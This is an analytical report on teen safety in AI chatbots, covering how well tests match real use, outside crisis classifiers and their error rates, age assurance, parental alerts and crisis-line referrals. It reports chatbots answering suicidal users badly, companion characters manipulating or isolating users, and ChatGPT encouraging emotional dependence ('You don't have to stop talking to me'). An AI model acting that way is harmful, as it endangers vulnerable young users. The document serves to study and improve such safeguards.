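### How closely the tests match a teenager's own chats

SAFE-Teen sent its messages directly to the models, bypassing the safeguards that consumer apps add. OpenAI objected to Common Sense Media's 2025 assessment on these grounds, telling Education Week (2025) that it "doesn't reflect the comprehensive safeguards we have put in place". The objection is fair for ChatGPT, so SAFE-Teen's figures don't measure ChatGPT's failure rate. They are closer to the failure rate of a small companion app that runs a commercial model without adding its own filter. MIRROR-Eval largely avoids this problem because it used the public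 products.

Mock and colleagues tested Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with minimal reasoning, to approximate what free users get, and with extra-high reasoning. With the teen-aware prompt, the model failed 19.8% of the criteria on immediate danger at minimal reasoning and 11.3% at extra-high reasoning, so teenagers who don't pay may be getting the version that fails more often.

Rankings don't carry over well from one test to the other. Gemini did much better than Grok in MIRROR-Eval, but in SAFE-Teen, without the prompt, Gemini 4 Argon failed about 61% of the time and Grok 4.7 about 43%. The two tests used different models, criteria and judges. A single ranking is therefore not a reliable guide for parents choosing a product or regulators comparing companies.

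It is also hard to know how well a language model imitates a distressed teenager. Clinicians rated the simulated teenager in SAFE-Teen "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the rest, but no teenagers checked it. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, a study of what young people typed, found that they seldom asked for support with mental health symptoms. It suggests that some may cope with distress through role-play instead. Tests built around open disclosures, and filters that look for them, would miss much of that distress.

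The most serious difference between these tests and real use is probably conversation length. The main conversations in the tests ran to about 20 exchanges, and only Juneja and Lomidze gave the chatbot an earlier history with the user. OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so a chatbot that passes a 20-exchange test could still fail a teenager who has been talking to it for months.

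## Outside classifiers that detect a user in crisis

In the MIRROR-Eval tests, companion chatbots fully recognised a suicidal user's crisis in only about half of conversations. Many companion apps run models that other companies trained, so their operators can do little to make the model better at recognising a crisis. But they can add a classifier from an outside supplier, which reads the conversation and warns the app's software of danger.

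### Three kinds of detector

A general moderation service is the easiest classifier to add. The operator sends it a message or an image, and it returns a score for each kind of harmful content. According to *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), OpenAI's service returns three self-harm scores: one for the subject in general, one for a stated intention and one for instructions. It also returns a yes-or-no flag. The operator has to decide whether to rely on that flag or set its own score threshold, and what the app should do when a message is flagged or exceeds the threshold.

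The second kind is a guard model that reads a written policy. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. It can classify a user's message, a chatbot's reply or a whole chat under that policy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. It returns a label and the reasoning behind it. Operators can download the model and run it themselves, so users' chats need not go to another company. But they have to write the policy, including its definitions and thresholds, according to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). A companion app's operator could write a rule to ignore a death in a story but flag a user's own plan for self-harm, then change the rule later without retraining the model.

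TechInformed reports that OpenAI acknowledges two drawbacks to this flexible approach: classifiers trained on many labelled examples can do better on some complex risks, and the computing power and time required can make it impractical to check every message. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that the larger version scored 46.3% on a demanding internal test, which supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. GPT-5 Thinking, a much bigger model, scored 43.2% on the same test.

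A clinical filter comes with a policy for identifying crises already written. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the health technology company Verily built from a language model with detailed clinical instructions. The filter checks whether a single message shows a crisis and, if so, labels the type: abuse, neglect, eating-disorder behaviour, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse or violence towards others. The operator still has to choose a suitable response to each type. The mental health company SonderMind (2026), for example, sorts messages into three groups: no issue, show resources and continue, and block.

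### How Verily tested its filter

Nelson and colleagues used language models to write 1,800 messages, half of which showed a crisis. Two clinicians labelled the messages and agreed almost perfectly. The researchers then tested Verily's filter, OpenAI's moderation service and an NVIDIA guard model on these messages. They repeated the comparison on 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from a published NVIDIA dataset, after the clinicians had corrected about 7% of its labels.

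| | Verily's filter | OpenAI's service | NVIDIA's guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's messages: sensitivity | 99.0% | 41.9% | 75.9% |
| Verily's messages: specificity | 99.2% | 99.9% | 75.6% |
| NVIDIA's messages: sensitivity | 98.2% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| NVIDIA's messages: specificity | 85.9% | 89.9% | 88.6% |

On its own messages, Verily's filter missed nine crises and raised seven false alarms. OpenAI's service missed 523 crises and raised one false alarm.

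Verily funded the study and employed all but one of its authors, including both clinicians who labelled the 1,800 messages. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the company also chose what to test, in a way that made the test easy. The harmless messages were about topics such as appointments, insurance bills and test results. None came from people who were grieving, joking about death or writing a sad story, whose messages are the most likely to confuse a filter in a companion app. About nine in ten of the crisis messages stated the risk explicitly.

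The comparison is also less fair to OpenAI's service than it looks. The service caught only 9.7% of messages about neglect and 20.8% of those about psychosis, but it isn't designed to detect either. It caught about 70% of messages about self-harm and 68% of those about suicide. The comparison used the service's yes-or-no flag, and an operator that set a lower threshold on the scores would catch more messages but also get more false alarms. Even so, missing about three in ten messages on the two subjects it does cover is a poor result when most of them were explicit.

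On NVIDIA's messages, Verily's filter still caught the most crises, but it wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless messages, compared with 0.8% of the harmless messages in Verily's own dataset. The three tools' specificities did not differ significantly on NVIDIA's dataset. NVIDIA had used some of these messages to train its guard model, which may have inflated that model's results.

Indirect messages are likely to be harder for any filter to detect. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a free classifier from the Canadian research institute Mila. It was nearly perfect on 1,200 synthetic examples, but its sensitivity was about 89% on a smaller set of indirect and coded examples. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) found in *Between Help and Harm* that all five chatbot models they tested also handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly.

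### A million chats

OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the same share of a million chats, or 1,500, come from users in crisis, and that Verily's filter checks each chat once, with the same error rates it had on Verily's own messages. It would catch 1,485 of the 1,500 and wrongly flag about 7,990 (0.8%) of the other 998,500. About 16% of its roughly 9,475 flags would be correct.

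The result depends heavily on which test supplies the error rates.

| Tool | Source of error rates | Crises caught, of 1,500 | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | Verily's messages | 1,485 | 7,990 | 16% |
| OpenAI | Verily's messages | 629 | 1,000 | 39% |
| NVIDIA | Verily's messages | 1,139 | 243,600 | 0.5% |
| Verily | NVIDIA's messages | 1,473 | 140,800 | 1.0% |
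| OpenAI | NVIDIA's messages | 1,323 | 100,800 | 1.3% |
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA's messages | 1,361 | 113,800 | 1.2% |

At the error rates found on NVIDIA's messages, about 99% of each tool's flags would be wrong. The 39% for OpenAI's service is also very uncertain, because its specificity was calculated from a single false alarm among 900 messages.

The most generous assumption is that the filter checks each chat only once. It actually checks single messages, so in a real chat it would have many chances to make a mistake. If a harmless chat had 20 messages and the mistakes were independent, about 15% of harmless chats would trigger at least one false alarm, and only about 1% of flagged chats would involve a crisis. Mistakes in the same chat tend to cluster, so the real figure would probably be between 1% and 16%. The estimate also assumes that 0.15% of users means 0.15% of chats, which may be wrong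 if people in crisis chat more often than others. Nelson and colleagues project that 72% of the filter's flags would be correct at a higher crisis rate of 2% of messages.

How an operator can safely respond to a flag depends on these numbers. At 16%, a pop-up with a helpline number is easy to justify, because fewer than one in 100 harmless chats would show it and the user could dismiss it in a second. At the filter's error rate on NVIDIA's messages, one in seven harmless chats would show it, and users would soon learn to ignore it.

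An alert to a parent needs more evidence. If every user were a child with a linked parent, the operator would wrongly alarm more than five families for each one it correctly warned. Some of those alerts would reveal a private conversation to a parent the child was afraid of, and that child might not confide in anyone again.

Calling the police on every unchecked flag would be indefensible, because about 8,000 of the 9,475 visits would be to people who were not in crisis. Krishnan and colleagues warn that an excessive response can lead to an unwarranted involuntary psychiatric evaluation and deter people from seeking help later. Someone would have to read each flagged conversation first, which at two minutes per flag would take about 316 hours for every million chats. Nelson and colleagues recommend using the filter for screening and having people check its alerts.

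### Reading the whole conversation

Sword Health, a digital health company, has tried to reduce mistakes by having a small classifier judge each user message together with everything earlier in the conversation. The classifier, described in *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026), labels the message as safe, a self-harm risk or a risk to others. The company's psychologists helped define "safe" to include past trauma, figures of speech and depression without suicidal thoughts, which general filters tend to flag.

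To test MindGuard, ten psychologists played patients in chats with an AI therapist, and three others labelled the 1,134 patient messages. The researchers set each tool's threshold to catch 90% of the dangerous messages. At that setting, the larger version of MindGuard wrongly flagged 3.1% of harmless messages, Llama Guard 3 flagged 6.6%, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard 8.4% and the smaller one 82.2%.

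The last figure may reflect the test more than the model. The researchers ranked messages by the probability each tool gave to the word "unsafe" in its answer. When a model reasons first, its reasoning has usually determined the answer by that point, so the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and leave little room to adjust the threshold. The test also contained only about 42 dangerous messages, so a few difficult ones could change the threshold considerably. MindGuard's lead over Llama Guard is more convincing because MindGuard raised about 34 false alarms and Llama Guard about 72.

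Farinhas and colleagues then connected the classifiers to chatbots. Whenever a classifier flagged a message, the software instructed the chatbot to respond to the risk. With GLM-4.6 as the chatbot, simulated patients in crisis received no safety response in 25.1% of conversations without a classifier and 7.6% with the smaller MindGuard. Conversations in which the chatbot engaged with the danger in a harmful way fell from 13.7% to 3.3%. The best general guard model achieved just under two-thirds of each reduction. GLM-4.6 also labelled MindGuard's training data and graded these results, so how it classified crises affected both the training and the score.

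MindGuard doesn't retain information from earlier conversations. It could have linked Adam Raine's last photograph to what he wrote in the same chat, but not to something he had said in a different chat months earlier.

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from the same company that adds a second check. Every message that the first classifier flags goes to a slower model, which reasons about whether the danger is real. On a set of single messages, this reduced false alarms from 10.0% of harmless messages to 1.6%, while sensitivity fell only from 88.8% to 87.7%. Applied to the million chats, the second check would remove about 84,000 false alarms and miss about 16 more people in crisis. The share of correct flags would rise from 1.3% to 7.6%, which is still far too low to justify calling the police.

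When the second model confirms a risk, the system gives the chatbot instructions based on clinical guidelines for its next reply. Psychologists judged replies from simulated conversations without knowing which ones had this help. The estimated chance of a proper response rose from 63% to 89% for a GPT-5 chat model and from 28% to 88% for a smaller open model. The instructions address the problem that MIRROR-Eval and SAFE-Teen found, in which chatbots recognised a crisis and still answered badly. The psychologists agreed only moderately about what counted as a proper response, but their disagreement can't explain a gain as large as the smaller model's.

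The system is weakest at timing. It detected 92% of dangerous conversations but only 57% of the individual messages that psychologists considered dangerous. Psychologists often disagree about the exact message at which a risk begins, so some of these misses are debatable. But in about a fifth of the dangerous conversations, the first flag came at least two messages after the psychologists' first warning, so the chatbot answered at least two messages from someone in danger before the system flagged anything.

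### How serious is the danger?

A yes-or-no flag gives the same result for a vague wish not to exist as for a plan to die by suicide tonight. Krishnan and colleagues tested whether existing tools could separate the two. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels: a mention without personal risk, suicidal thoughts, signs of planning, and an attempt or immediate danger. Each level calls for a different response, from offering resources to emergency care.

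OpenAI's moderation service could roughly separate the two lower levels from the two higher ones, but it overstated the danger of many posts. With the better of two methods for converting its scores into levels, it put 69 of the 123 planning posts and 21 of the 54 posts about suicidal thoughts in the top level. An operator that called an ambulance for everyone in that level would send many ambulances to people who needed a different kind of help.

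Ordinary language models did better when the researchers gave them the psychiatrist's written definitions. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, chose the right level for 59% of posts and was within one level for 89%. It cost about $1 per thousand posts and took about half a second per post, so an operator could afford to run it on messages that a cheaper filter had already flagged. Asking the model to reason first made it worse on the long Reddit posts but better on short statements.

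The comparison favours the language models because one psychiatrist wrote the definitions, labelled the posts and wrote the models' instructions. The researchers also set the thresholds for OpenAI's scores by hand. Because every post came from a forum about suicide, the study can't show how often these tools would raise an alarm over an ordinary message. A severity rating is therefore useful as a second step after a crisis filter, but this study doesn't support replacing the filter with it.

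### Rules that clinicians can check

When a classifier wrongly flags a message, its operator often can't tell why. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a filter that makes every decision traceable. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology set four rules for a chatbot's reply. A person in crisis must receive a recognised crisis resource, and someone in at least moderate distress must receive a referral to a professional. The reply must not give a dose for any medication it names, or encourage self-harm or disordered eating.

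The filter reads the user's message and the chatbot's reply. A language model answers 15 factual questions about them, such as whether the message mentions lethal means. A simple text search answers the sixteenth, which is whether the reply contains one of the US emergency or crisis numbers. Ordinary software then applies the rules to the 16 answers. If the reply breaks a rule, the operator learns which one and which facts led to that result. The operator can then let the reply through, add a referral or replace it.

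The researchers compared this with an LLM judge that received the same rules and produced a verdict directly. Of 65 replies that already contained a crisis number, the judge marked 55 as still needing one. When the researchers asked the same model whether those 55 replies contained a crisis resource, it answered yes for 54. An operator that relied on such a judge would block or rewrite many replies that already complied.

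However, the traceable filter required a crisis resource in 48.1% of cases where the clinicians saw no need for one, compared with 28.4% for the judge. A major cause is that the filter defaults to the more dangerous answer when the language model can't answer a question. On 500 borderline health questions that most guard models classified as harmless, the filter blocked 16% of replies, added a referral to 73% and left 11% unchanged.

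Before the rules and questions were revised, the filter had blocked 6% of those replies. The researchers could trace most of the increase to a reworded question about sudden distress, which the model often failed to answer clearly. The advantage of this approach is that an operator or regulator could find the same fault and fix it. Lyu and colleagues say the filter isn't ready for users, and a companion app that added a referral to nearly three-quarters of its replies would probably lose users.

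### Guarding against the chatbot's own replies

The detectors from Verily and Sword Health look for danger in the user's messages. A companion chatbot can also harm someone who isn't in crisis, for example by manipulating them or discouraging them from seeing friends. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested for these harms and then used the failures to train an output filter.

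The test used 1,300 situations, each with a simulated user, a matching companion character and one of 13 types of harmful behaviour to provoke. Ten language models played the characters in separate conversations of one, three, five and seven exchanges. On average, the harmful behaviour appeared in 9.80% of conversations with one exchange, 19.71% with three, 25.08% with five and 28.14% with seven. At seven exchanges, the rate was 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.9% for Qwen3-32B, so the choice of model affected the rate more than the length of the conversation did.

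A longer dialogue has more replies, and one bad reply makes the whole dialogue unsafe, so the rise doesn't show that the models' safeguards wear off. If each reply had carried an independent 9.80% risk, about 51% of the seven-exchange dialogues would have failed, far more than did. New failures in those dialogues were less common in the last two exchanges than in the second and third. OpenAI has described safeguards weakening over much longer conversations, which this test didn't cover. A filter has to check every reply, because about 84% of the unsafe seven-exchange dialogues began with a safe reply.

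These rates also overstate how often failures occur in ordinary use. The researchers told the simulated users which behaviour to provoke and instructed them to apply pressure, and they simulated those users with the model that was best at causing failures.

To build the CompanionGuard filter, the researchers cut each failed dialogue at the first bad reply. The text up to the previous reply became an example of safe conversation, and the text including the bad reply became an unsafe one. Training on these pairs teaches a model to spot when a conversation goes wrong. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 16,846 examples and kept 857 for testing. The filter reads the dialogue and the latest reply, then labels that reply as safe or as one of the 13 types of harm.

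The main measure was macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision and sensitivity into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

F1 is high only if precision and sensitivity are both high. A detector with 47% precision and 80% sensitivity has an F1 of 59%. To get macro-F1, the researchers took the plain average of the F1 scores for the 14 labels, so a rare type of harm counts as much as a common one.

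| Model | Macro-F1, all 14 labels | F1, safe or unsafe only |
|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 68.31 | 77.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.21 | 78.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.87 | 78.61 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 37.36 | 58.51 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.20 | 26.41 |

The existing guard models did badly even though the researchers gave them the same list of harms. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of only 27 on replies involving self-harm and suicide. Llama Guard 3 scored zero on all four harms specific to relationships: disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity.

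CompanionGuard's main advantage is in naming the type of harm. An operator that only wants to block bad replies would care more about the last column, where two general language models did slightly better. Those scores are less impressive than they seem, because 528 of the 857 test examples were unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 76. Accuracy distinguishes CompanionGuard from such a filter more clearly, at 73.5% versus 61.6%.

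Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, had also supplied the labels. When the researchers asked it to act as a guard without telling it which harm to look for, it matched those labels only 72% of the time, which suggests that many of the examples were borderline. On a separate collection of real companion conversations, CompanionGuard's macro-F1 fell to 41.52. That was still well above Llama Guard's 23.34, so the training helped, but a company shouldn't expect the headline score in its own app.

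### Evidence from live use

None of these studies tested an outside classifier on live conversations in a working chatbot. The closest evidence comes from an operator's own classifier. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 randomly chosen sessions from Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employed most of the paper's authors.

An LLM judge flagged 800 sessions for possible suicide risk or self-harm. Ash's classifier had caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed that the classifier had missed 80 real cases. In 77 of these, the chatbot itself had given the user a crisis resource. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

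If all 456 sessions were genuine, the classifier caught 85% of the known cases. The true figure could well be lower, because nobody checked those sessions and clinicians found no risk in about three-quarters of the judge's other flags. The judge may also have missed cases. The study doesn't report how often the classifier raised false alarms, so its precision in live use is unknown.

The 77 rescued cases are good evidence for having two layers that work differently. In one session, the classifier missed messages that made sense only with the user's earlier explanation, while the chatbot, Ash, understood them and offered help. Slingshot AI had trained Ash for mental health support, so a companion app whose model lacks that training can't count on the same result.

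Crises were also far more common in Ash than in the million-chat example. If the 456 sessions were genuine, about 2.7% of all sessions involved suicide risk or self-harm. If Verily's filter had the same error rates there as on Verily's own messages, about 77% of its flags would be correct. The same filter could therefore be precise enough to alert a human counsellor in a therapy app but far too imprecise to do so in a general assistant.

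Outsiders can test a live product without access to users' chats by sending it scripted cases. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai did this with ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that the product's crisis alerts appeared inconsistently, even when the user described a specific plan for self-harm.

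## Age checks, parental alerts and referral to crisis lines

A crisis classifier can detect danger in a conversation, but it doesn't establish whether the user is a child. Operators use age assurance for that, and they use parental alerts and referrals to crisis lines to get the user help from a person after the classifier flags a message.

### Four ways to establish a user's age

The simplest age check is self-declaration, in which users enter a date of birth. Its error rate depends on how many children lie, which an operator can't work out from the dates entered. ChatGPT users state their age when they create an account. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers opened accounts with stated ages from 13 to 19, and none of them were asked for proof.

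An identity document gives an exact date of birth, so the errors come from forged or borrowed documents. The checking company can check for a borrowed document by comparing its photograph with a live selfie. Forgeries seem to be a serious weakness. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* includes a summary of a 2025 US government test, whose results suggested that most document validation was "disastrously ineffective". That finding covers the industry as a whole and gives no error rate for any one supplier.

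OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, to check documents and selfies, and Chai says it uses Persona too. When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors, it said it would combine its own age model with outside tools, including Persona. A fault at Persona could therefore affect several of the best-known chatbots at once.

Face-based age estimation needs only a selfie. A program trained on photographs of people of known age estimates how old the person looks. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes a continuing test of these programs by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The August 2025 update covers 20 developers. On immigration-office photographs of people aged 18 to 24, the average error ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years, depending on the program.

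With errors that large, a cut-off at 18 would let many 17-year-olds through. Operators can instead use a rule called Challenge 25, which passes anyone who looks 25 or older and requires everyone else to prove their age another way. The table shows how five of the algorithms would perform under that rule.

| Developer | 17-year-olds wrongly passed | 18-year-olds sent to another check | Adults aged 18 to 71 sent to another check |
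|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1.9% | 97% | 14.0% |
| Regula | 2.4% | 96% | 12.6% |
| Yoti | 6.7% | 91% | 9.2% |
| Viante.AI | 37.3% | 55% | 3.6% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 52.2% | 41% | 4.8% |

Idemia's algorithm stops nearly every 17-year-old, but only by also stopping nearly every 18-year-old. The last column weights every age from 18 to 71 equally, so an app with mostly young users would send a larger share of its adults to a second check. Raising the challenge age to 28 would cut Idemia's 1.9% to 0.7%, but 19.4% of adults would then need a second check.

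Error rates also differ by sex and birthplace. One algorithm from Innovatrics wrongly passed about 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa but none of the 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. Hanaoka and colleagues found that most algorithms passed under-age girls more often than under-age boys.

Age estimation technology is still improving. The developer Dermalog had the lowest Challenge 25 error in NIST's May 2026 results, at 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The article doesn't give the ages that figure covers, so it may not be comparable with the figures in the table.

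NIST's results don't show how well ChatGPT's selfie check works. Persona wasn't among the 20 developers, though it may use one of their algorithms. NIST also used photographs that officials had taken and didn't test disguises, so a teenager determined to fool a phone camera might succeed more often than these figures suggest.

### How OpenAI predicts age from behaviour

The fourth method requires nothing from the user. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI said the model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page from November 2026, also lists the general topics the user discusses. The prediction can change, so an account that has been in the adult version for months may move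 to the teenage one.

The help page says the prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rates. The only published error rate comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report. According to Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, the model mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, 120,000 of every million teenage users would get the adult version, though OpenAI may have improved the model since then. The Decoder reports that in January OpenAI's wellbeing advisory board unanimously opposed a planned mode for erotic content, partly because its members expected minors to find a way in.

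Age checks also mistake adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version. Lowering the threshold to catch more minors would misclassify more adults. Because ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, wrongly moving even 1% of its adults would affect millions of people.

In an outside test, the model failed to identify any of the users who presented themselves as minors. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute, where he works, sent about 1,000 messages over a week from accounts registered to adults. The messages mentioned puberty, school lockers and middle-school homework. When the testers eventually wrote that they were 13, ChatGPT replied with a remark about how much people's growth varies at that age. None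 of the accounts moved to the teenage version.

That seems inconsistent with a 12% error rate, but the accounts were new, and the model relies partly on an account's history. The testers were also presumably adults working office hours, when many teenagers are at school. The model might do better with a real teenager's account after several months. Even so, the first week matters, and a system should not miss evidence as easy to detect as a plain statement of age.

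OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that users who "state their age is between 13 and 17" go into the teenage version automatically. This may mean only the age they give when they sign up, but a parent could reasonably expect it to cover a child who mentions her age in a chat.

### What changes in ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 for free and paid personal accounts worldwide, with full availability in Australia due three weeks later, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). It runs within ChatGPT rather than as a separate app or model, and the Youth AI Safety Institute describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for users it believes are 13 to 17.

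Teenagers using this version should see less graphic violence, fewer dangerous viral challenges and less content that promotes extreme dieting. ChatGPT should refuse sexual, romantic or violent role-play. OpenAI also instructs the model not to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The app reminds teenagers to take breaks, warns them before they upload sensitive images and shows them no advertisements. Other features encourage them to work through their homework instead of asking for the answer.

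The testers compared ChatGPT's answers from before and after the launch. It still refused explicit sexual role-play. The instruction about emotional dependence had less effect, and Fowler says answers in conversations about friendship were no better than before. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." A similar instruction had brought only partial improvement in SAFE-Teen.

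If OpenAI moves an adult to the teenage version by mistake, the adult keeps their account and receives an email and an on-screen prompt to verify their age. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teenage settings, which can take up to an hour, and stops predicting that user's age.

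A child the model mistakes for an adult gets no such prompt. The child may not know about the mistake, or may prefer the adult version, and the parents can't see the chats. OpenAI is therefore much more likely to learn of errors that annoy adults than of errors that leave children unprotected.

### From a flagged message to a parent

OpenAI introduced parental alerts in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. The alerts work only if a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts. Either can send an invitation to link, and the other has to accept it.

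ChatGPT's systems first look for signs that the teenager may be at risk of self-harm. If they find any, "a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation", OpenAI said at the launch. If the reviewers see acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, updated in November 2026, says the alert briefly describes the concern and may list sources of help. It never includes the conversation. Since August 2026, reviewers have also sent alerts about disordered eating. OpenAI may also notify parents if it suspends or closes a teenager's account over violence.

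Human review can screen out false alarms, but it takes time. OpenAI's target is to send an alert within an hour.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the alerts on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent account. Testers posed as four girls aged 13 to 17 who had suicidal thoughts, harmed themselves or had an eating disorder. They disclosed the danger explicitly and kept talking for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

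During several weeks of broader testing, the institute received four alerts, all on accounts with hundreds of earlier messages. Before the August launch, one account sent 541 messages that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource. It triggered two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. Another account, tested after the launch, triggered two alerts within an hour of testing on the relevant subjects. Later conversations about the same dangers triggered no further alerts.

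The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that accounts must have been linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and then added this requirement to a help page. Some test accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer, but the institute doesn't say how many of each.

The second group's results still reflect badly on OpenAI, but the evidence for the institute's explanation is weaker. Accounts with a long history had also been linked for weeks and had sent far more messages, so they had more chances to trigger an alert for any reason. The three-hour delay is a problem in itself, because a parent might link the accounts in response to signs that a child is in trouble that evening.

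If the accounts aren't linked, no parent receives an alert, even if the teenager clearly describes the danger. The teenager still gets the stricter settings if OpenAI knows or predicts their age. Teenagers can also unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI then notifies the parent, but the alerts stop. Consumer Reports quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which advised OpenAI on the controls, as saying that "savvy teens can easily bypass" them.

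### When the parent is the danger

One of the institute's four test characters was a 14-year-old girl whose mother had died and who lived with an abusive father. In one message, apparently written for this character, the girl says that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. In a real family, the father would probably have been the linked parent. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure, but an alert could have been worse for this child than no alert. The lack of an alert probably wasn't a deliberate attempt to protect her, since the other three characters didn't trigger alerts either.

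OpenAI's help page has no separate procedure for homes with an abusive parent. A reviewer who reads the conversation could presumably decide not to send the alert, but the page doesn't mention that option or anyone else the reviewer might contact. Leaving out the transcript limits what an abusive parent learns, but he still learns that his child has been talking about self-harm, and he may guess what else she said.

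Teenagers also have little control over who gets the alert. They can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, and only adults can name a trusted contact. If a teenager unlinks her account because she is afraid of her parent, that parent is notified. Letting teenagers name a second adult, such as a grandparent or school counsellor, would help some, though reviewers would still have to decide whom to contact.

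### Referral to a crisis line

Referral to a crisis line is the only one of these measures that doesn't require the operator to know the user's age or family. In the US, chatbots usually give the number 988, which reaches the national Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, or refer the user to Crisis Text Line.

A chatbot with users around the world needs an up-to-date directory of crisis lines, because these services differ in their phone numbers, languages, opening hours and the ages they serve. OpenAI's page for parents links to Find A Helpline, a directory run by ThroughLine, a New Zealand company that also supplies listings to technology companies. Third-party directories like this get little attention as a safety layer, but if a number is out of date, the referral fails even if every classifier worked.

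The Youth AI Safety Institute tested how often ChatGPT made a referral at all. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 messages about mental health needed a crisis resource. According to Fowler, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its answers to such messages before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. Even if a general medical resource counted as a referral, the new version missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made.

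ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. That may be good advice for most, but it does little for a child who has no such adult. The answers were also about half as long as before, which may be why some hotline numbers disappeared. OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teenage settings may not have caused the decline.

There is little evidence on whether users follow referrals, and the best study predates today's chatbots. In 2019, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock published a randomised trial with users of Koko, a peer-support app, whose posts a classifier had flagged as signs of a crisis. Only 22% said they were very likely to use the services the app suggested. Common reasons for not using them were that users just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

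Some users then saw a short automated exchange that addressed such worries, and their reported use of crisis services was 23% higher. Fewer than half of the participants answered the follow-up questions, so the true effect could be smaller. The study still suggests that a chatbot should ask what is stopping someone from calling. ChatGPT apparently repeated the same advice to Adam Raine instead.

The reason "just wanted to chat" is a particular problem for companion chatbots, because chat is what they offer. Operators could learn more by counting how many users tap a helpline link and comparing different wordings, although they couldn't see whether someone later called.

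### Objections on privacy and access

Age prediction raises a privacy objection because it analyses everyone's behaviour, including that of adults who have given no reason to doubt their age. Users can opt out of OpenAI's prediction only by verifying their age through Persona, which also collects data about them, and only if their account offers that option. TechRadar reports that adults placed in the teenage version resented having to give up privacy to correct OpenAI's mistake.

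OpenAI says on its age prediction page that it never receives the selfie or document. Persona deletes them within seven days, and OpenAI keeps only a date of birth or an age estimate. That limits the damage from a data breach, but a thief could still take whatever Persona held that week. Face-based estimation can work without storing a photograph, as Hanaoka and colleagues point out, so even a week seems longer than necessary for simple selfie checks.

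Teenagers have privacy interests of their own, and the prospect of a parental alert may stop some of them from confiding in a chatbot. ChatGPT's parental controls also include a setting that lets OpenAI use conversations from a teenager's linked account to improve its models. An earlier version of the company's help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed this setting as off by default, but the November version lists it as on. A parent who knows about the setting can turn it off.

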